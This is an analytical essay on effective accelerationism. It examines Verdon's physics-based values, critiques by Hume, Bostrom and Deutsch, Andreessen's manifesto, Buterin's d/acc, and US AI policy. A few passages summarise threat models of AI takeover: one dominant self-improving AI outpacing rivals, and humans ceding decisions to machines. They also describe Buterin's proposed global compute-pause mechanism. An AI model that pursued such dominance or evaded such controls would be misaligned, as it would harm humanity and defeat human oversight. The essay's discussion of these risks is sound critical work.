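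In a better example, Hsu imagines a world in which one region slows AI down and another develops it without restraint, and he expects the second to dominate. Something similar happened in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, when Britain used steamships and better guns to force China to open more ports to foreign trade. Winning let Britain impose its wishes on the Chinese coast but didn't show that selling opium was right. Likewise, a forecast that growth-loving values will win is about power and doesn't show that those values are right.

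Verdon could avoid Hume's objection by making his advice conditional: if you want what you care about to survive, you should accelerate. But he also says that a species that stays the same becomes less and less fit, while one that changes very quickly loses its resemblance to what it was. This trade-off makes the advice doubtful. Suppose a civilization replaces 2% of its values every year to keep up with its rivals, replacing old and new ones alike. After a century, about 13% of its original values remain. Its descendants may be thriving, but that gives someone attached to the original values little reason to accelerate.

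### Growth for the sake of consciousness

Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord have a more appealing argument, which starts from the idea that life and intelligence are a very special state of matter. Verdon points out that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, so preserving life and intelligence for long means spreading there. The Sun is slowly brightening, and in about a billion years the Earth will probably be too hot for most life. Verdon gives Hsu the nearer example of an asteroid, which he says an Earth that accelerates could deflect but one where a world government holds technology back could not.

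This argument avoids Hume's objection to deriving values from facts, because it starts from a value, the survival of consciousness. But growth is then only a means to that end, so we have to ask how much growth would serve it, and how soon. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once every 100 million years, so a delay of 1,000 years carries about a 1 in 100,000 chance of an impact. If hurrying to avoid that delay added a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI would wipe out all conscious life, the added risk would be about 100 times the asteroid risk.

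Human-made dangers make delay look worse. If nuclear war and engineered diseases together had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilization each year, a civilization that stayed as it is would have a 37% chance of surviving them for 1,000 years. Better technology might lower or raise that risk, so this argument can support going faster in some fields and slower in others, but it gives no general reason for maximum speed.

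In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom considered how quickly a civilization should develop if the goal is as much happy conscious life as possible. Galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of what a civilization could ever achieve. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth more than avoiding that delay. On this view, caution is far better than haste, as long as it does reduce the risk.

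A commenter quoted in *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* argues that effective altruists who are utilitarians "kind of have to accept" that maximizing consciousness is good even if it does nothing special to preserve humanity. That seems right about utilitarians who give equal weight to every being's happiness, but Bostrom's arithmetic still implies that they shouldn't rush.

### Whether any values have a better foundation

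Verdon's critics can't prove their own values either. He objects to hedonic utilitarianism, which he associates with effective altruism. It holds that we should maximize pleasure and minimize suffering, but no experiment shows that pleasure is good. Verdon tells Hsu that people can easily hide bad assumptions in ordinary language, and that the laws of physics are the only fundamental place to start.

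If no values have a foundation, though, the value of capturing energy has none either. This reply can show that e/acc is no worse founded than its rivals, but it is incompatible with the founders' claim that e/acc has special authority.

People can also compare values without tracing them to a foundation. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defended a view of this kind in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He agreed that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", but pointed out that nobody can derive a scientific theory from observations either. Scientists guess at explanations and then criticize them, and he thinks people can do the same with moral ideas, using facts in some of their criticisms. In April 2023, Deutsch and Tanett discussed whether the physics of e/acc is "legit" on their podcast, *Reason Is Fun*, in an episode that also featured Jezos.

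Under Deutsch's method, e/acc's values deserve consideration even if no law of physics implies them, and so do the objections to them. Verdon makes a good objection to hedonism. He says that maximizing pleasure would lead to slot machines, endless short videos, and people lying around on drugs in virtual-reality headsets. Many people would agree that this is a bad way to live, but they would be judging it by their sense of what a good life contains. Low energy use couldn't be their reason, because the headsets use plenty of electricity.

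His alternative is to treat pleasure and pain as noisy signals of something more basic. He argues that pain warns an animal that it might die, so we should aim at persistence itself instead of focusing on the signal. This may well explain why pain evolved, but a patient who asks the dentist for an anesthetic already knows about the tooth and still wants the pain to stop. If pain were bad only as a warning, we would have little reason to relieve the pain of the dying.

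Verdon also compares people who find e/acc too little concerned with humans to the people who shouted at Galileo for saying the Earth was not at the center. Galileo could point to the phases of Venus, which anyone with a telescope could check. It's hard to think of comparable evidence for the claim that energy capture is good. Astronomers also didn't conclude from the Earth's position that people should care less about it.

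### Verdon's physics in the 2026 interview

Verdon can at least measure his preferred metric, free energy capture, which he told Hsu "can be derived from the equations of physics". Energy is certainly easier to measure than happiness, but being easy to measure doesn't make a quantity a measure of value. Weight is easy to measure too, and an elephant isn't better than a person because it is 70 times as heavy. A physicist can derive how much energy a civilization captures, but can't derive from physics that capturing more is better.

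For the link between persistence and energy, Verdon relies on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and says he is preparing papers with people from Friston's school. Friston's theory is about animals that keep themselves in the states they expect to be in. They do this by keeping down a quantity he calls free energy:

F = D[q(s), p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is what the animal senses, s is the hidden causes of what it senses, and q(s) is the animal's guess about those causes. D measures how far the guess is from the best possible one, p(s|o), and is never negative. The last term, −ln p(o), is the "surprise", which is high when the animal's model makes its sensations improbable. If a fish's model gives a 99.9% chance of being wet, being wet has a surprise of 0.001 and being dry has a surprise of 6.9.

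Friston's free energy is a statistical quantity that isn't measured in joules. In his theory, animals minimize it, whereas Verdon wants civilization to capture as much thermodynamic free energy as it can. Verdon says only that the two go together. They often do, since most animals have to eat to stay in familiar states, but a hibernating black bear survives the winter by cutting its energy use by about three quarters.

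Friston's critics have asked why an animal that dislikes surprise doesn't sit in a dark room where nothing happens. He answers that animals expect food and movement, so an empty room would soon surprise them. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on the kind of animal. His theory describes how creatures pursue the states they expect, but not whether those states are worth pursuing.

Using more energy can even shorten the time something lasts. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass shines at about a thousandth of its power, so it will last for trillions of years, while the Sun will last about ten billion. Verdon tells Hsu that he wants to maximize the "coherence time" of civilization, roughly how long it holds together. A civilization living on a fixed store of fuel could double that time by halving its power use, which would move it down the Kardashev scale.

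He doesn't always put persistence first, either. Asked to imagine the future he fears, he described a world government that uses a single powerful AI to manipulate everyone. He said "I would rather die than let that outcome happen", and gave moving to Mars as the alternative. He predicts that such a world would stagnate and be destroyed by an asteroid, but when he also calls it "no way to live", he is rightly judging it by the lives people would have in it.

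*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* raises a problem with applying the physics to the universe as a whole. England's mathematics describes a system driven by energy from outside, as the Earth is by the Sun. The universe has no known outside source of energy, so his result does not show that it has a will for people to follow.

Even on Earth, life makes little difference to total dissipation. The essay compares a tree with bare soil. The leaves turn some of the sunlight into sugar, which the tree later burns, while the soil warms up, but in both cases nearly all the light ends up as heat. Mercury, which has no life, receives roughly the same total sunlight as Earth because it is much smaller but much closer to the Sun.

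### Four cases and five measures

The goals that Verdon treats as parts of one thing diverge when applied to cases. Four cases, each lasting a year, are enough to show this.

- A wildfire burns 1,000 square kilometers of forest, consuming three million tonnes of wood.
- A black hole with the mass of ten Suns swallows one kilogram of gas, which falls straight in.
- A vast network of computers runs on a thousand times humanity's present power. It solves hard problems and builds more of itself, but nothing in it feels anything.
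- A small civilization of 100,000 people lives well on 2,500 watts each.

The figures below are rough and are based on the assumption that the heat from everything except the black hole ends up at about 290 kelvin. Complexity here means having many parts that do different jobs. Rank 1 is the highest.

| | Entropy produced (joules per kelvin) | Energy used (joules) | Complexity | Intelligence | Conscious experience |
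|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 3 (2 × 10¹⁴) | 2 (5 × 10¹⁶) | 3 | none | none |
| Black hole | 1 (1.5 × 10²⁵) | 4 (almost none) | 4 | none | none |
| Computing network | 2 (2 × 10²¹) | 1 (6 × 10²³) | 1 | 1 | none |
| Small civilization | 4 (3 × 10¹³) | 3 (8 × 10¹⁵) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

After taking in a single kilogram, the black hole has produced several thousand times more entropy, because entropy is heat divided by temperature and the black hole is only a few billionths of a degree above absolute zero. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* argues that anyone who wants to produce entropy from a supply of nutrients should throw them into a black hole, since no amount of bacterial growth could come close. The essay also cites a 2010 estimate by the astronomers Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver that the largest black holes hold more than 10²⁰ times as much entropy as all the stars.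 The claim that the universe favors whatever makes the most entropy therefore implies that it favors black holes.

The energy column is also odd in placing the black hole last, which it does because the gas only adds to the black hole's mass and no energy is used for anything else. A Kardashev rating would rank the wildfire above the people while the fire burned.

How complex something is depends heavily on the definition of complexity. Seen from outside, a black hole is about the simplest object there is, since its mass, spin and electric charge describe it completely. But its enormous entropy suggests a vast number of hidden arrangements, so it would rank as the most complex if complexity meant the length of a full description. If the network consisted of a billion copies of one machine, the people might be more complex than the network.

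E/acc's founders clearly don't want to create black holes everywhere. Verdon would say that he means energy captured for the "sustenance and growth" of civilization, which rules out the fire and the black hole but not the network. Hsu suggested to him that a physics-based test of progress might be whether a species had done something visiting aliens would find impressive, such as capturing half of its star's energy. Verdon agreed, though such aliens would notice the network long before they noticed 100,000 people.

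If intelligence is the "ultimate good", as Verdon says elsewhere in the interview, the network again ranks first of the four. The people rank first only in the last column. Since the founders speak of spreading the light of consciousness and deny that unconscious machines will win, conscious experience seems to be the measure they need. They may also want energy and intelligence, but as ways to get more conscious experience. They would also have to say whether the experience should be good, because a galaxy full of miserable conscious beings would score well on all five measures.

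Thermodynamics provides no basis for choosing that column. The choice depends on believing that experience matters, which is the sort of value Verdon hoped to replace. He could add that value to e/acc. Turing Church reports that he calls e/acc a framework that others can fork, meaning copy and change. A version that put conscious experience first would be easier to defend, but it would be much closer to the utilitarianism he rejects.

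### Whether unconscious machines will lose

Beff Jezos and bayeslord wouldn't need to choose between intelligence and consciousness if the two always came together. In the July notes, they predict that "zombie" intelligences will be at an evolutionary disadvantage, which would mean that competition fills the universe with conscious minds. If they are wrong, competition could produce a computing network that feels nothing, and everything they hoped to preserve would disappear while energy use and intelligence kept growing. They give no argument for their prediction beyond a guess that enough intelligence brings consciousness with it.

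The American psychologist William James had made a better argument by 1890. Burns hurt and food tastes good, as we would expect if feelings guide behavior and evolution shaped them to guide it well. If feelings did nothing, an animal could enjoy being burned and still pull away, and it would be a strange coincidence that our pleasures and pains match our needs so well. So consciousness probably does something useful that a creature without it would lack.

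James was arguing partly against Huxley, who in 1874 had compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no effect on the engine. Evolution does keep many by-products. Blood is red because the molecule that carries oxygen happens to be red, and the color does nothing for us inside an artery. Huxley's defenders can say that one brain process both pulls the hand away and produces the pain. But they then have to explain why that process produces pain rather than pleasure, so James seems to have the stronger argument.

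Even if awareness is useful to animals, it may not be the only way to do what it does. Airliners fly faster than birds without flapping their wings. Chess programs beat every human player, and few people think the programs feel anything when they win. Practice also often makes us less aware of what we are doing. An experienced driver changes gear in the middle of a conversation, more smoothly than a learner who thinks about every change. If awareness helps mainly with unfamiliar problems, competition might preserve it only where such problems are common, or replace it with something that uses fewer resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom worried about a society full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

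Philosophers often use "zombie" more strictly, for an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences, an idea David Chalmers made famous in the 1990s. Such a zombie would eat the same food and make the same decisions as the person, so neither would have a competitive advantage, and the founders' prediction would be false by definition. The founders must therefore mean machines that work differently from conscious ones. Whether those machines would lack experiences depends on which differences matter for consciousness, which nobody knows.

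Some evidence from people supports the founders. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision, insist they can't see an object but can point to it far more often than chance. They do worse than people with normal sight, and they rarely use what they can't consciously see unless prompted. But the damage removes a lot of ordinary processing along with the experience, so it's hard to know which loss explains these limits.

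Evidence about machines depends on a theory of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a brain is conscious of information when the brain broadcasts that information to many specialized systems at once. Engineers could build two otherwise similar AIs, one with such a workspace and one without, and compare how much each achieves per joule. A large and lasting advantage from the workspace would support the founders. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical wiring, and its supporters think ordinary digital computers have almost none, whatever program they run. If they are right, both AIs would have almost no consciousness, so an advantage for one of them would not support the founders.

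A large experiment published in 2025 tested predictions of both theories on 256 people, and the results partly contradicted each. The claim that zombies will lose is therefore not absurd, but it is too poorly supported to risk the future of consciousness on.

Verdon now sounds less certain about machines. He told Hsu that their consciousness is only beginning to be seriously debated, and described present AI models as having little or no interest in their own persistence. They start up with a set of notes, like the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories, then do a bit of work and shut down. Companies pay for that work without asking whether the models feel anything. If the models feel nothing, their success already counts somewhat against the 2022 prediction.

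### Roon and the single replicator

In an online exchange in July 2026, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon rejected e/acc's appeal to physics, saying that "physics doesn't tell us this at all". Roon also warned that one replicating pattern could take nearly everything.

The warning matters because Verdon expects a varied future. He tells Hsu that "anything that can happen will happen", and that there will be modified humans, people merged with machines, and machines with no tie to humans. But replicators that compete for the same resources tend not to share them. A small but lasting growth advantage, like that of the machine economy that spent nothing on people, is enough for one of them to end up with nearly everything. The winner doesn't have to be conscious, or wiser or happier than the others.

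The history of life gives some support to both men. All known living things descend from a common ancestor and use nearly the same genetic code, so if there were ever rivals with a different chemistry, none that we know of survived. One pattern took over, but it then split into millions of species, because forests, deserts and oceans suit different ways of living, and because parasites and predators thrive on whatever becomes common. Copies of an AI might diverge in the same way, but they might also be much better than genes at copying themselves exactly and at removing any copy that changed.

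Verdon thinks the greatest risk from AI is a large gap in capability, which would let one company or country dominate the others. To prevent it, he wants open-source AI and a right to own computing power, modeled on the American right to bear arms. These proposals may be good, but he would not need them if physics guaranteed variety. He also cannot base his objection to domination on physics, since he calls the rulers of a centralized world "parasites", and parasites are very good at capturing free energy.

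## Techno-optimism and the spread of the label, 2023

At the end of 2022, e/acc was still a small circle of mostly anonymous Twitter accounts. OpenAI had released ChatGPT that November, and people who had never thought much about AI began to argue about its dangers. In March 2023 more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI".

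Engineers and investors who disliked these warnings could show it by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles. Marc Andreessen did so, as did Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. The New Atlantis reports that the movement also caught the attention of co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. According to Studio Dirt, many well-known Silicon Valley figures used the label in their profiles, but many more ordinary users did too, perhaps hoping to be counted among them.

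A profile is too short to explain the thermodynamic argument, and people could add the e/acc label because they liked nuclear power, were annoyed by regulators, or had friends who used it. In an informal Twitter poll, accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. Mother Jones describes e/acc as the belief that speeding up profit-driven innovation is a moral good, and quotes Beff Jezos calling charity "a waste" because, unlike a company, it doesn't sustain itself and grow.

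Nadia Asparouhova, writing in The New Atlantis, thinks e/acc was a reaction to a hostility towards technology that began well before ChatGPT. Journalists had admired startup founders for years, but after the 2016 US election many people blamed social media companies for Donald Trump's victory. Some tech workers felt remorse and tried to repair the harm. Others turned to Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin, or to "progress studies", which looks for ways to speed up science and construction. Then some AI developers began to warn about AI, whereas the people building the technology in earlier booms had mostly been enthusiastic about it. E/acc pushed back against all of this, which would explain why it appealed to so many people who didn't work on AI.

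Followers agreed more about what they opposed than about what they wanted. They called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. The founders' position on AI safety was milder than such insults suggest. Bayeslord wrote that e/acc supported work on alignment, which aims to make AI act as people intend, and called it valuable "reliability engineering", but he wanted the "apocalyptoids" to lose. In March 2023 the musician Grimes warned the founders that their style was frightening people into demanding regulation.

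### Andreessen's manifesto

In October 2023, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a list of beliefs, most of which begin with "We believe". He borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and includes Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Beff Jezos and bayeslord come first among the saints only because the names are in alphabetical order and their Twitter handles start with an @ sign. Andreessen also calls the market a form of intelligence and praises "embracing variance", as the founding notes do.

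Andreessen reverses Land's conclusion that people are temporary parts of the machine. He writes that the machine is "not anti-human" and "works for us". Even when he adapts a violent passage about poetry by the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, he writes that technology must force the unknown to bow "before man".

Andreessen makes the growth claim only in economic terms and doesn't appeal to thermodynamics. He writes that societies "grow or die", and that technology and markets have driven an upward spiral for hundreds of years. He doesn't treat the spiral as inevitable, since he wants people to propel it deliberately and quotes David Deutsch's view that the future is open.

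Andreessen wants intelligence and energy to drive each other upwards "to infinity". Smarter people and machines would find cheaper ways to produce energy, and cheap energy would run more machines. Verdon would count the energy use itself as progress, but Andreessen measures success by falling prices, because a family whose bills fall can buy more with the same income. He hopes that abundance will let the population grow to 50 billion or more. This suggests he would choose a future with people over one with only machines, so he doesn't claim that growth in energy use and intelligence outranks human survival. He also doesn't commit to substrate neutrality. He writes that engineers are making sand think, but he never says that the welfare of thinking machines matters.

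The manifesto depends most on the harmony claim. Andreessen supports it with the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors and their companies keep only about 2% of the value that new technology creates. Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic" because the other 98% goes to everyone else. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for past innovations and mostly leaves out harm to bystanders. A company could keep only 2% of the measured benefit and still leave society poorer, like the polluting factory.

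Andreessen also argues that free markets guarantee high employment however good machines become. He relies on comparative advantage, an idea from the economist David Ricardo. For example, a machine might be able to write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine is better at both, but cooking a meal takes it as long as writing five reports, while a meal takes the person only as long as one report. If the person cooks and trades each meal for three of the machine's reports, both gain, so the person still has useful work.

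Ricardo's argument doesn't show that the work will pay enough to live on. If anyone can rent another such machine for a dollar an hour, its labor adds 5 cents to the cost of a meal, and nobody has a reason to pay a person more than 5 cents an hour to cook. Many other things would be cheap too, but growing food takes land and energy, and the machines' owners could outbid the cook for both. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after tractors arrived, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

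Unlike horses, people can own machines and vote. Someone with shares in the machines could live well on a very low wage, and a government could tax the owners to support everyone else. Andreessen accepts welfare for the vulnerable but rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". If wages did collapse, nearly everyone without shares would be vulnerable, and welfare for the vulnerable would be hard to distinguish from a universal basic income.

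Andreessen argues against caution on the grounds that AI could save lives, so slowing it down causes deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 30 million deaths. But an AI disaster could also kill the roughly 8.3 billion people alive now, so each extra percentage point of risk that AI kills everyone amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Even counting only people alive now, the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered that risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Andreessen does not weigh this risk against the lives AI could save, and he lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a "demoralization campaign" against technology and life.

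### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in November with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, pointing out that life expectancy rose enormously over the past century despite two world wars. He thinks delaying technology in general by even a decade would do great harm. He links to Jezos's summary of e/acc and describes the movement as "fundamentally about an appreciation" of the benefits of progress. That description would fit Andreessen's manifesto better than the founding notes, which shows how far the label's meaning had moved in 18 months.

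Buterin doesn't think markets will choose the right technologies by themselves. London's air is much cleaner than it was during the Great Smog of 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering, because people passed laws and signed treaties. Solar panels became cheap partly because governments paid for research. He explicitly credits this kind of deliberate action rather than an inexorable "techno-capital machine".

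Buterin is most worried about AI, which he considers a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. He thinks it might kill everyone, and cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance at 5–10% on average. He also doubts that people would have much of a life under friendly machines. When he asked for fictional futures with superintelligent AI that people would want to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where humans live in comfort for centuries. But the machines in the novels make all the important decisions, and Buterin thinks the humans are little more than pets. He doesn't expect people to stay in charge by giving the machines orders, because civilizations that let the machines decide would outcompete those that didn't.

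This directly challenges the harmony claim, because Andreessen and Verdon rely on competition to keep AI good for people. Verdon hopes that many rival AIs will keep each other in check, but Buterin doubts it because of his experience with Ethereum. One program once ran on more than 70% of the computers that keep the network secure, and its share fell below 45% only because people deliberately spread the work. He fears that the strongest AI could improve itself and pull ahead before anyone could restore the balance.

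Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as air filters that remove viruses, faster vaccines and more secure software. He argues that making defense easier also protects freedom. Switzerland's mountains helped it survive among powerful neighbors without a powerful ruler of its own. In the same way, a city with clean indoor air has less need to order people to stay home during an epidemic.

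Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds security flaws is useful to the engineers who fix them and to the criminals who exploit them. Buterin admits that the categories blur but thinks they are still useful, just as the idea of freedom is useful even though people disagree about what counts as free. A harder problem is that defenses such as air filters and vaccines won't stop a superintelligent machine. His long-term answer is for people to merge with AI, first through devices that connect brains to computers and eventually, perhaps, by uploading their minds. He wants humanity to survive but doesn't think human minds have to be biological. He would count merging with AI as survival as long as people kept control of their lives.

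Buterin's essay drew approval from both sides. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about it on its podcast, thinks it may be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes have ever shared with approval. Critics worried about AI told Buterin that his plan would take decades, while superintelligence might be only a few years away. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he proposed making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If liability wasn't enough, he would support having the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. The approvals would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't favor one company.

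### Why people with different values back the same policies

The founding notes, Andreessen's manifesto and Buterin's essay differ on four questions.

| | Founding notes (July 2022) | Andreessen (October 2023) | Buterin (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is progress for? | Greater and smarter civilizations that use more free energy | Abundance for people, and many more people | Human freedom, safety and potential |
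| Must people survive? | They don't say, but have no "particular allegiance" to biology | He takes it for granted | Yes, and they must keep control of their lives |
| How likely is an AI catastrophe? | No estimate | He dismisses the worry | Likely enough to need special care |
| Who should steer? | Markets, with nobody in charge | Markets and the people who build things | People acting together, without a single authority |

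Andreessen and Buterin give similar answers to the first question, and both want people to survive. Yet Andreessen's policies are much closer to those of the founding notes. If a government proposed that companies must get a license before training a large AI model, Andreessen would object because he expects AI to save lives, while someone who accepts the ranking claim would object because licenses slow the growth of intelligence. The two could fund the same campaign without realizing that they disagree. Buterin also dislikes licenses, because they could leave AI in the hands of a few companies, but he would accept a global pause, which the other two would oppose.

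A person's forecast of the danger from AI can shape their views on AI policy more than their values do. A techno-optimist and someone who ranks growth in energy use and intelligence above human survival would support different policies only if that growth began to threaten human survival, because only the techno-optimist would then have a reason to stop pursuing it.

Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the American level of energy use and then multiply that by 1,000. Americans use roughly 10,000 watts each, so at 1,000 times that rate, 8.3 billion people would use about 8 × 10¹⁶ watts. This is 1.09 on the Kardashev scale, past Type I. Nearly all of this energy would end up as heat, at about 160 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, compared with the about 240 that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If the extra heat came from nuclear power, as he proposes, the planet would warm by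 about 35°C even without any greenhouse gases, and most of it would become uninhabitable.

Andreessen could easily solve this problem by moving industry into space or settling for less energy, because he values energy as a way to improve people's lives. Someone who wanted energy for its own sake would need another reason to care whether the Earth stayed habitable. But a techno-optimist who has decided in advance that all such warnings are propaganda may not notice the danger, and may keep accelerating past the point where, by his own values, he should stop.

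### A study of what AI leaders write

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to measure excessive trust in technology among the people who run and fund AI companies. He started with 19 of them, including several venture capitalists and the heads of OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. He then chose the seven who had written most about AI and technology, and analyzed two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. Andreessen's two were the manifesto and "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay from June 2023.

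Pérez-Urbina labeled individual sentences with codes. Twelve codes mark excessive trust in technology, such as the belief that it will bring about a utopia, and each has an opposite for sentences that contradict the belief. Ten more describe how a writer responds to concerns about AI, for example by acknowledging a risk or dismissing it. He counted the codes per 1,000 words, gave the more important ones double weight, and calculated two scores:

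Adherence = PRO − ANTI

Balance = min(PRO, ANTI) / (PRO + ANTI)

PRO is the weighted total for trust in technology, and ANTI is the total against it. A text with a PRO of 10 and an ANTI of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. Balance runs from 0, for a completely one-sided text, to 0.5.

The texts varied widely, but the average one leaned moderately towards trust in technology. Andreessen's two texts were extreme, with high adherence and low balance. His manifesto contained the most dismissals of concerns and was the only one of the 14 texts that didn't acknowledge any. A 2023 speech by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about the company's safety policy was strongly one-sided in the other direction.

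These scores describe texts, and Pérez-Urbina warns against treating them as measures of what a person believes. An executive may write differently for regulators than for investors. The scores also rest on only two texts per author. Another researcher might choose different codes or weights, though no reasonable choice of weights would make the manifesto look balanced.

The scores can't separate techno-optimism from the ranking claim. One of Pérez-Urbina's examples is the sentence "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind." It gets two codes with double weight, so in a text of 2,000 words it adds two points to PRO. None of the codes records who is supposed to benefit, so a writer who promised a glorious era for the machines that replace mankind could score just as high.

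### Forbes, Verdon and the charge of self-interest

On 1 December 2023, *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, partly by comparing recordings of the two voices. Many of his followers were angry that the magazine had identified him against his wishes, but *Forbes* argued that his growing influence made his identity a matter of public interest. Verdon confirmed it, and posted a photograph under his real name the next day. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale introduced him as a physicist who had led work on quantum computing and AI at Google's research laboratory, Google X. Verdon had since founded Extropic, a startup that aims to use the random motion caused by heat to do computations for AI.

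The man who told engineers to build AI as fast as possible was therefore selling hardware for it. A few days earlier, Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, had made the broader accusation that both e/acc and effective altruism put a "thin philosophical veneer" on the tech industry's old desire for money and power. She asks which billionaires have adopted either philosophy and then decided they shouldn't be so rich. In her view, Andreessen wants to return to a time when people admired founders and left them alone. He had reasons to miss that time, since his firm had bet heavily on cryptocurrency, tech workers were organizing, and Congress was holding hearings on AI. White also says that arguments about whether AI will cure every disease or kill everyone distract people from the harm AI already does, such as reproducing bias and weakening artists' rights.

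White's argument gives readers a good reason to check Andreessen's predictions, especially where he leaves out the risks. It can't show that they are false, because an investor can profit from a belief and still be right, as many investors in vaccines have been. Her explanation also fits Andreessen, whose firm makes money if AI companies grow, better than it fits a student who added "e/acc" to a profile and probably had no money in those companies. Asparouhova's explanation fits the student better. Buterin noticed something similar, writing that safety advocates mostly told AI developers to stop, while e/acc told them they were already heroes.

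Self-interest also poorly explains the claim that growth outranks human survival. A company can attract customers and investors by promising cheap energy and longer lives, but it is unlikely to attract them by saying it wouldn't matter if machines replaced them. If White is right about what investors wanted from e/acc, they had good reason to keep its praise of markets and drop its indifference to biology, as Andreessen did.

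## Accelerationism in American politics, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump for president. Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) counts them among many leading technology figures who did so that summer. Andreessen's manifesto contains the sentence "We believe in accelerationism", but the two men gave other reasons for their choice. SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024) quotes Horowitz saying that "the future of our business", of technology and of America was at stake, and that Trump was the right choice for "Little Tech", meaning startups. On the podcast announcing their endorsement, they complained about President Biden's policies on cryptocurrency and AI, and about his plan to tax the richest Americans on gains in shares they hadn't sold.

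Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, announced two days before the election that he would vote for Trump, according to Nightingale's *Tech billionaire, lifelong Dem Mark Pincus endorses Trump*. He had given $1 million to each of the past four Democratic presidential campaigns. After Trump won, Pincus mentioned effective accelerationism by name. This shows that he connected the result with the movement, but not that the movement was the reason for his vote.

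Beff Jezos was delighted by Trump's election victory. Schneider's *The Marriage of Platforms and Politics Is Complete* describes Jezos's election-night post, a photograph of Trump with Elon Musk and Dana White, who heads a martial arts league. The caption was "CEO, CMO, CTO of the USA". The next day Jezos wrote that America was "back in the warm embrace of the techno-capital machine".

Most of the industry's elite had not come to support Trump. Quartz reported that more than 215 venture capitalists had pledged to support Kamala Harris, and The New York Review of Books judged before the election that Trumpism was still a minority position among them. But the minority gained influential positions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen's firm to work on AI policy in the White House.

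### The reasons officials gave for speed

Three days after his inauguration, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that commits the United States to global dominance in AI "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Trump told officials to identify actions taken under Biden's 2023 AI order that conflicted with this policy, and to suspend or undo them. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government.

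Vice President JD Vance explained the policy to foreign leaders in Paris that February, saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and making sure that workers gain from it. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that the future of AI won't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, he promises "a new industrial revolution" if regulators don't deter people from taking the necessary risks.

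Vance added that he didn't mean all concerns about safety "go out the window", according to *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025). He also said, when talking about jobs, that AI would never replace human beings, a claim Land would probably not make in any context.

The January order called for an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan compares AI to the space race and expects the winner to gain economically and militarily. It also predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. Most of its recommendations are about removing rules and building data centers and power plants, but it also calls for research into how AI models work and how to control them, and for government tests of whether the best models could help someone make weapons.

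Neither Trump nor Vance appeals to thermodynamics in these texts or suggests that human survival is optional, and the plan doesn't either. All of them present speed as a way to make people, or at least Americans, richer and safer. This is a nationalist form of techno-optimism. The policy may still be unsafe, since people can endanger something they value if they underestimate the danger.

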